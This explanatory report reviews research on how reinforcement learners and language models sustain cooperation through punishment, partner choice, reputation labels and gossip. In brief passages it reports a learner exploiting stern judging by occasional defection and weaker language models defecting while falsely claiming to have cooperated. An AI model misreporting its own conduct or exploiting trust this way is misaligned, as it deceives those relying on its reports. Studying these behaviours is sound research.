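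Each punishment took 10 points from the punisher and 3 from the target. If the target had defected, the punisher received compensation. Dasgupta and Musolesi compared two amounts of compensation.

| Compensation for punishing a defector | Net result for the punisher | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 7 points | Loses 3 | Agents did not learn to punish, and cooperation failed |
| 12 points | Gains 2 | Agents learned to punish defectors, and cooperation emerged |

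With the lower compensation, a better reputation was not enough to make punishment worthwhile, even when agents used reputations to choose their partners. With the higher compensation, punishing a defector benefited the punisher immediately. The experiment shows that agents can learn to punish when the designer rewards them for it, but it does not explain why selfish agents would otherwise accept the loss from punishing.

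When agents benefited from punishing, populations with both partner choice and direct punishment cooperated somewhat more, and more steadily, than those with direct punishment alone. Without partner choice, cooperation rose and fell slightly in later episodes, as agents punished less when defection was rare and some then began to defect again.

Early in training, many agents punished cooperators, which discouraged cooperation. They later learned to punish almost only defectors. Where agents could choose partners, they also came to favour those that had punished defectors, so these punishers played more games. Direct punishment with partner choice produced the highest total reward of all the combinations tested, because the agents rarely needed to punish by the end.

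Adding partner choice slightly slowed the growth of cooperation when uninvolved agents did the punishing. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that this was because the combination was harder to learn.

They did not test partner choice without any punishment. In the closest case, the one with lower compensation, agents could choose partners but didn't learn to punish, and they failed to cooperate. This seems to contradict Anastassacos and colleagues, but the experiments differed. Here, punishing agents continued to explore, so some random punishment remained and reduced rewards. The populations were also smaller, and reputation was a running total instead of the latest move. Training may also have been too short for partner choice to work by itself, since the agents in the earlier experiment were still defecting against everyone after 2,000 episodes.

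## Reputation: when third parties retaliate

Reputation can deter defection even when agents cannot choose their partners, because any later partner can refuse to cooperate with a defector. For this to work, agents need a rule for which acts deserve a bad reputation, and the rule must not give one to agents who punish defectors.

### Four rules for judging an act

Most theory uses a one-sided donation game, in which one agent (the donor) either helps another (the recipient) at a cost c or refuses. Each agent has a public label, good or bad, and an observer gives the donor a new label after every game. Smit and Santos (2024), in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, describe four well-known assessment rules for choosing the new label.

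| Rule | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

Image scoring looks only at what the donor did. The other three rules also take the recipient's label into account.

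Suppose that A, B and C all start out good, with b = 3 and c = 1. A refuses to help B and becomes bad under every rule. C then refuses to help A because of what A did to B, which saves C 1 point. In the third game B can help C, and B helps only good agents.

Under image scoring, C is now bad, so B refuses to help C, and C misses out on 3 points. Refusing C makes B bad as well. C would have done better to help A, but then A would have gone unpunished for exploiting B. Under simple standing and stern judging, C stays good and receives the 3 points.

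Simple standing and stern judging differ if C is lenient and helps A. Under simple standing, C stays good but loses 1 point and gains nothing. Under stern judging, C becomes bad and also loses B's help, for a total loss of 4 points.

### How often partners must see a reputation

Geng and colleagues calculated how visible reputations have to be under image scoring. In their model, an agent sees its partner's label with probability q and treats a partner as good if it cannot see the label. An agent that defects saves c and becomes bad. In the next round its partner sees the bad label with probability q and withholds b. Cooperation is therefore stable if

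γq > c/b.

With γ = 0.9, b = 3 and c = 1, partners must see the label in at least 37 per cent of games. Population size does not matter, as with other public records.

However, Geng and colleagues programmed their learners to defect against every bad partner, so the learners only had to decide how to treat good ones. This assumption matters because under image scoring, or any other system that records only past moves, an agent has as much reason to help a bad partner as a good one. If γq is above c/b, a learner that is free to choose does better by helping both, so nobody punishes bad partners. The condition therefore shows when the threat of punishment would work, but not that selfish learners would carry it out.

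Rules that excuse justified refusals avoid this problem. Theorists have identified eight combinations of an assessment rule and a strategy that can sustain cooperation. These "leading eight" include simple standing and stern judging. Geng and colleagues found that all eight are stable for learners if γ > c/b and agents almost always see each other's labels. In their simulations, learners that began by always defecting could reach each of the eight.

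Labels also make credit assignment easier. An agent only needs to know its own label, which changes as soon as it defects, and no longer has to remember whom it has wronged. A Q-learner that sees this label can connect the defection with the punishment in a single step, without the noise from long gaps between the two.

### Why learners ignore the labels

A stable rule with a strong incentive may still fail. In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, García and colleagues, 2021), ten Q-learners played the donation game in random pairs, with both agents choosing at the same time. A central judge labelled them using the stern judging rule and made a mistake once in a thousand judgements. Training lasted 10,000 episodes of 200 encounters each, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99.

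With b/c = 5, the learners mostly defected, and stern judging worked hardly any better than a rule that labelled everybody bad. Evolutionary models predict about 70 per cent cooperation in the same situation. Even with b/c = 10, the learners reached only about 40 per cent cooperation.

The learners had little reason to cooperate because their partners ignored the labels. Earning a good reputation is worthwhile only if enough partners reward it. Anastassacos and colleagues tested this by adding agents with a fixed strategy of helping only partners labelled good. Cooperation rose suddenly when these agents made up 20 per cent of the population, and most learners then adopted the same strategy.

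A simple calculation, original to this report, gives almost exactly this threshold. Suppose all the other learners defect. A learner that helps a good partner gives up 1 point and earns a good label, which brings 5 points in the next round if the next partner is a seeded agent. In a population of ten with one seeded agent, a learner meets that agent in one game out of nine, so the label is worth 0.99 × 5/9 = 0.55 points. With two seeded agents it is worth 1.10 points, slightly more than the point given up. Without seeded agents, then, a good reputation earned the learners nothing, and they responded correctly by defecting.

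#### Agreeing on what "good" means

The labels had no built-in meaning for these learners. Under stern judging, an agent that helps bad partners and refuses good ones always gets a bad label, so a population can cooperate just as well with the meanings of the labels reversed, as long as all its agents interpret them the same way.

Anastassacos and colleagues also tried adding a reward based on what an agent's strategy would earn against a copy of itself, which makes defection less attractive. Cooperation rose to as much as 75 per cent. Most agents now responded to labels, but some helped partners labelled good while others helped those labelled bad. Seeded agents solved this problem because they all interpreted the labels the same way. With the added reward, one seeded agent in twenty was enough for at least 90 per cent cooperation.

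Cooperation was even harder to achieve when the agents had to learn how to assign labels. A randomly chosen agent judged each game and received no reward for doing so. Without seeded agents or an added reward, the population learned to defect. When half of the agents were seeded, the learners cooperated with each other only about 30 per cent of the time. With both, cooperation reached 80 per cent.

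These learners judged each other by image scoring in about three-quarters of cases. Learners that are free to choose have no reason to punish under this rule, but here the seeded half of the population punished bad agents regardless, which may explain why the rule lasted.

### Which rules learners can follow

Smit and Santos had more success with 50 Q-learners, divided into a majority of 45 and a minority of 5. Agents saw whether a recipient was good or bad and whether it belonged to their own group. The assessment rule could also treat acts within a group differently from acts between groups, which gives 256 possible rules.

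In theory, cooperation was high and both groups earned similar payoffs only if the rule applied simple standing or stern judging to each kind of encounter. Some of these rules did not reliably lead learners to cooperate, even with b/c = 10, though stern judging fell only slightly short of the theoretical prediction. At lower values of b/c, stern judging also became unreliable, and the outcome depended on how many agents started out with cooperative values.

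Stern judging is probably easier to learn because it gives a stronger reason to refuse bad recipients. Suppose that everyone else helps good agents and refuses bad ones, with b = 10 and c = 1. Under simple standing, an agent gains only the 1 point it saves by refusing a bad recipient, since it stays good either way. Under stern judging it also keeps a good label worth about 10 points, so the difference is about 11. By the earlier rule that the number of samples falls with the square of the difference, a learner would need about 120 times fewer samples to detect it, if the noise were equal. (This explanation is original.)

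The learners also had help with credit assignment. When an agent received or was refused a donation, the algorithm credited the result to the agent's last act as a donor. This is the right act to credit, because the agent's label depends only on that act. The designers built this connection in, whereas the agents in the experiment by Anastassacos and colleagues had to learn it. This may be one reason why stern judging worked so much better here at the same b/c.

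If the majority always defected, reputation could not sustain cooperation even among members of the minority. With 50 agents, one minority member meets another in only about 8 per cent of its games. At b/c = 5, a good label that only the minority respects earns an agent about 0.4 points, less than the 1 point it gives up to earn the label. The majority could still cooperate among themselves if the minority defected.

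#### Reputation without labels

Baker tested whether agents could learn to track reputations without labels or an assessment rule. In each round, two of three agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma while the third watched. Some of the agents trained with the same uncertain shared rewards as in Baker's two-agent experiment. They then played for purely selfish rewards in two tests.

In one test, the agent only watched until the last round, when it met a partner that had either always cooperated or always defected. Agents trained only on selfish rewards treated both partners alike, as did agents with shared rewards but no uncertainty. Agents trained with uncertainty usually defected against the defector and cooperated with the cooperator, although they had never played either one before.

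The other test was harder. The agent first played a few rounds with a cooperative partner, then watched this partner play a permanent defector, and finally met both of them. If the cooperative partner retaliated, the agent saw both players defect and had to distinguish retaliation from exploitation, as simple standing and stern judging do. In some training runs, agents cooperated with the earlier partner up to 60 percentage points more often than with the defector, but they were far from consistent. They learned this distinction only if they had often trained against older versions of other agents.

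Agents can therefore learn to judge others without a central rule, at least in a group of three. But they needed shared rewards during training, and selfish learners never learned to do it.

### Tracing an act through other agents

Lin and colleagues studied an easier problem than Anastassacos and colleagues did, in which a single learner joins a population that already uses reputations and does not change. The learner still has to work out how its actions affect the way others treat it. Suppose the learner helps B, and B gives it a good rating. C later sees the learner's improved reputation and helps it. This also changes C's own reputation, which affects how others treat C, and so on. Lin and colleagues call the difficulty of tracing these effects the influence attribution problem.

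Ordinary reinforcement learning uses no knowledge of the steps between an act and its later rewards. The method proposed by Lin and colleagues, the reciprocity gradient, calculates how a small change in each step affects the next one and multiplies these effects together. For the shortest path through one later partner, the effect of giving slightly more is

−c + b × (∂σ/∂a) × (∂s/∂σ) × (∂a′/∂s),

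where a is the learner's donation, σ the rating it receives, s its reputation and a′ the later partner's donation. If b = 10, c = 1 and each of the three effects is 0.5, the result is −1 + 10 × 0.125 = 0.25, so the learner should give more. If the later partner ignores reputations, the last effect is zero and the learner should give less. The full method adds up all such paths, including those that run through several other agents.

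The learner can't see how its partners make decisions, so it trains neural networks to predict their donations and ratings from what it has observed. It then uses these networks to calculate the effects.

#### The main experiment

The learner played with two agents whose behaviour was fixed. The defector never gave, and the cooperator gave more when both its own reputation and its partner's were high. After each game, the recipient rated the donor. The learner trained one network to choose donations and another to choose ratings. It had to give to the cooperator but not to the defector, and to rate the cooperator well enough to keep it generous.

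With b = 10 and c = 1, the learner reached 99 per cent of the full-cooperation payoff, and in all 20 runs both networks learned to respond to differences in reputation or behaviour. Three standard methods that learned from sampled rewards reached 69 to 80 per cent. In all ten runs of each method, they ended up donating the same amount and giving the same rating, whoever the partner was and whatever it had done.

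Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the gradient, but their learner also trained extensively on its models of the other agents, while the standard methods learned only from real games. Training a standard method on the same models would show how much the gradient contributed.

A learner that understands a reputation system may also learn to exploit it. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against two agents that used stern judging, the learner averaged 3.62 points a round, more than the 3 points for mutual cooperation. It occasionally defected against partners with good reputations and collected the temptation payoff of 5 before its own reputation fell.

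#### When each pair meets only once in each role

In the main experiment, the same agents met repeatedly within an episode, so part of the benefit might have come from direct reciprocity. An additional test gave each of three agents only one chance per episode to donate to each of the others, making six games in total. Any two agents still met twice, with their roles reversed, so the test reduced repeated contact but did not remove it.

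The table shows the learner's payoff as a share of the payoff from full cooperation. The "proud" cooperator in the third row gave more when its own reputation was high.

| What the learner trained | Fixed partners | Repeated meetings | One meeting in each role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donations | Two using simple standing | 91% | 70% |
| Donations | Two using stern judging | 73% | 73% |
| Ratings | Proud cooperator and defector | 92% | 89% |
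| Donations and ratings | Conditional cooperator and defector | 98% | 80% |

The percentages in the first two rows overstate how much was learned, because a learner that never gave anything would have scored about 56 per cent there. The high score for ratings is also weak evidence of learning, because in a longer comparison under the same restriction, the learner and all three standard methods gave nearly constant ratings, which Lin and colleagues consider close to the best response in that case.

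The last row is the most informative because the learner needed both networks. In six of the seven runs, the donation network still distinguished between partners with good and bad reputations. The rating network failed in all seven runs, giving every donor the same rating.

Lin and colleagues found the cause by measuring how strongly the reward affected each network during training. The signal reaching the rating network was five times weaker than with repeated meetings, and the signal reaching the donation network was more than twice as strong. They had already set the rating network's learning rate 100 times higher to compensate for its weaker signal, but this was no longer enough.

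The two networks differ in how much they depend on meeting the same agent again. If the learner gives generously, the recipient's rating improves the learner's reputation, and a third agent can reward it, so the learner benefits even if it never meets that recipient again. But when the learner rates another agent, the rating mainly changes that agent's reputation and behaviour. The learner benefits most if it meets that agent again, and the restricted schedule removed most of these meetings.

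Shorter episodes may have contributed to the failure. An episode had about 18 games when agents could meet repeatedly but only 6 in the restricted test, so any rating had less time to have an effect. A test with the same number of games and more agents would separate the two explanations.

A larger population creates a further problem for the rating network, even when agents meet repeatedly. Each agent's reputation depends on ratings from everyone it has helped or refused, so in a population of N, one learner controls only about 1/(N − 1) of it. When Lin and colleagues trained only the ratings, in a game where half of the other agents were cooperators and each donation took more points from the donor, the payoff fell from 1.20 points per game with three agents to between 0.58 and 0.96 in populations of 5 to 30.

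Reputation can replace repeated meetings as a reason to treat others well, but it gives agents much less reason to report accurately on what others do. The equilibrium that Zhu and colleagues derived for agents that never meet twice has the same weakness. Recipients in it report truthfully, but they would do just as well by lying, because their reports don't affect their own payoffs.

### Gossip among language models

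Language models may report honestly without such an incentive because they have already learned how people use gossip. Zhu and colleagues tested eight models in a donation game in which no pair met twice and agents alternated between donor and recipient. They showed theoretically that cooperation can be an equilibrium in this game if recipients send public messages about donors, but not if only the two participants know what happened.

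The experiments compared agents with and without these messages. A recipient chose one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism, and wrote a short comment on the donor. Donors could read all earlier messages. Zhu and colleagues told every model to care only about its own long-term payoff. They described the game as endless, with a discount factor of 0.99, but each agent made only four decisions as a donor.

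| Model | Cooperation without gossip | Cooperation with gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |

Each figure is an average over five runs. The runs varied widely for Gemini, Kimi and Qwen, so differences among these three mean little. But gossip increased cooperation in every model, and in six of them cooperation rose from zero.

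When Zhu and colleagues told the models how many rounds the game would last, cooperation was no longer an equilibrium. The models they classed as reasoning models (the last four in the table) then mostly defected even with gossip, while some chat models kept cooperating. Reasoning models also cooperated less when the discount factor was lower. They seem to have responded to the incentive and not just to the friendly tone of the messages.

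The models' written explanations give some idea of how they reached their decisions. Cooperative agents' explanations mentioned their reputation and future partners. Explanations from agents that defected despite gossip stressed that they would never meet the recipient again, which ruled out direct reciprocity. These explanations overlooked indirect reciprocity, even though others would read about what the agents had done.

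These agents read in their instructions that the recipient would publish a message and that future partners might act on it. The experiment therefore shows that language models can use gossip once they know about it. Q-learners face a much harder task because they have to discover reputation from their rewards. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

#### Defectors and liars

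Zhu and colleagues added an agent that always defected and never sent messages. As negative reports about it accumulated, the other agents cooperated with it less and less. In another test, two agents always defected, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the two liars. An agent can check a report about a past partner against its own experience, and the more capable models learned to discount the false reports.

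In another test, donors could report on their own behaviour. The strongest reasoning models mostly cooperated and reported honestly. Weaker models sometimes defected and claimed to have cooperated, which reduced their payoffs in the long run.

When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a single digit, 0 or 1, cooperation fell sharply unless they also told the agents which digit was positive. Agreeing on a meaning was also the problem that divided the Q-learners. Even when told the meaning, several models cooperated less than they did with full messages. A written comment can explain why a donor refused, so readers can tell a justified refusal from exploitation.

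### False reports, private opinions and new identities

The success of the language models against two liars does not show how much dishonesty a reputation system can tolerate. A simple extension of the earlier condition gives an estimate for random errors. If a share e of all labels is wrong, a defector escapes a bad label with probability e, and a cooperator gets one by mistake with the same probability. Defecting then raises the chance of a bad label by only 1 − 2e, and the condition becomes

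γq(1 − 2e) > c/b.

With γ = 0.9, b = 3, c = 1 and labels that everyone can see, cooperation can survive when up to about 31 per cent of the labels are wrong. This calculation is original and assumes, like the condition it extends, that agents always punish partners with a bad label. Deliberate lies can do more damage than random errors because liars can choose their targets, so a group of defectors that only has to mislead its next partners does not need to corrupt a third of all reports.

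#### Opinions that drift apart

So far, everyone has seen the same label for each agent. In practice, agents may form private opinions from different information. Lin and colleagues cite a 2018 finding by Christian Hilbe and others that the leading eight can become unstable when observers disagree.

The assessment rules differ in how easily disagreement spreads. Suppose two observers disagree about whether B is good, and both watch A decide whether to help B.

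| Rule | Observers' opinions of A if A helps B | Observers' opinions of A if A refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Agree | Agree |
| Simple standing | Agree | Disagree |
| Stern judging | Disagree | Disagree |
| Shunning | Disagree | Agree |

Under stern judging, a disagreement about B always produces a disagreement about A, whatever A does. The next agent that deals with A inherits the problem in turn. Image scoring never passes on a disagreement because it ignores the recipient's reputation, but for the same reason it can't excuse justified retaliation. The rule that learners followed most reliably with public labels is therefore the most vulnerable one when opinions are private. (This comparison is original. It follows directly from the definitions of the rules.)

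Gossip can restore agreement among agents' opinions if they all read the same messages and trust the same sources. It is less effective if each agent uses its own experience to decide which reports to discount, as the more capable language models did.

#### Starting again under a new name

A defector may also be able to discard its identity. In the model by Geng and colleagues, an agent treats a partner as good if it cannot see the partner's label. A defector that takes a new name before each game therefore always looks good, as if q were zero, so it saves c every time and is never punished.

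A price for new identities limits this. A defector will not accept a loss of γqb if it can avoid the loss by paying less for a new name. To deter defection, the price must therefore be higher than c, about the same as the cost of one act of cooperation. (This too is an original calculation.)

Alternatively, agents can treat newcomers as bad until they have proved themselves. A new name then brings no advantage, but honest newcomers have to help others for a while without getting anything back. In the experiment without records, the learners that defected against every new partner arrived at a similar solution. Their hazing worked because established partners stayed together, so each agent rarely had to go through it. Under random rematching, a newcomer has no lasting partner to win over, so it can escape the initial distrust only if others see and remember what it does under its new name.
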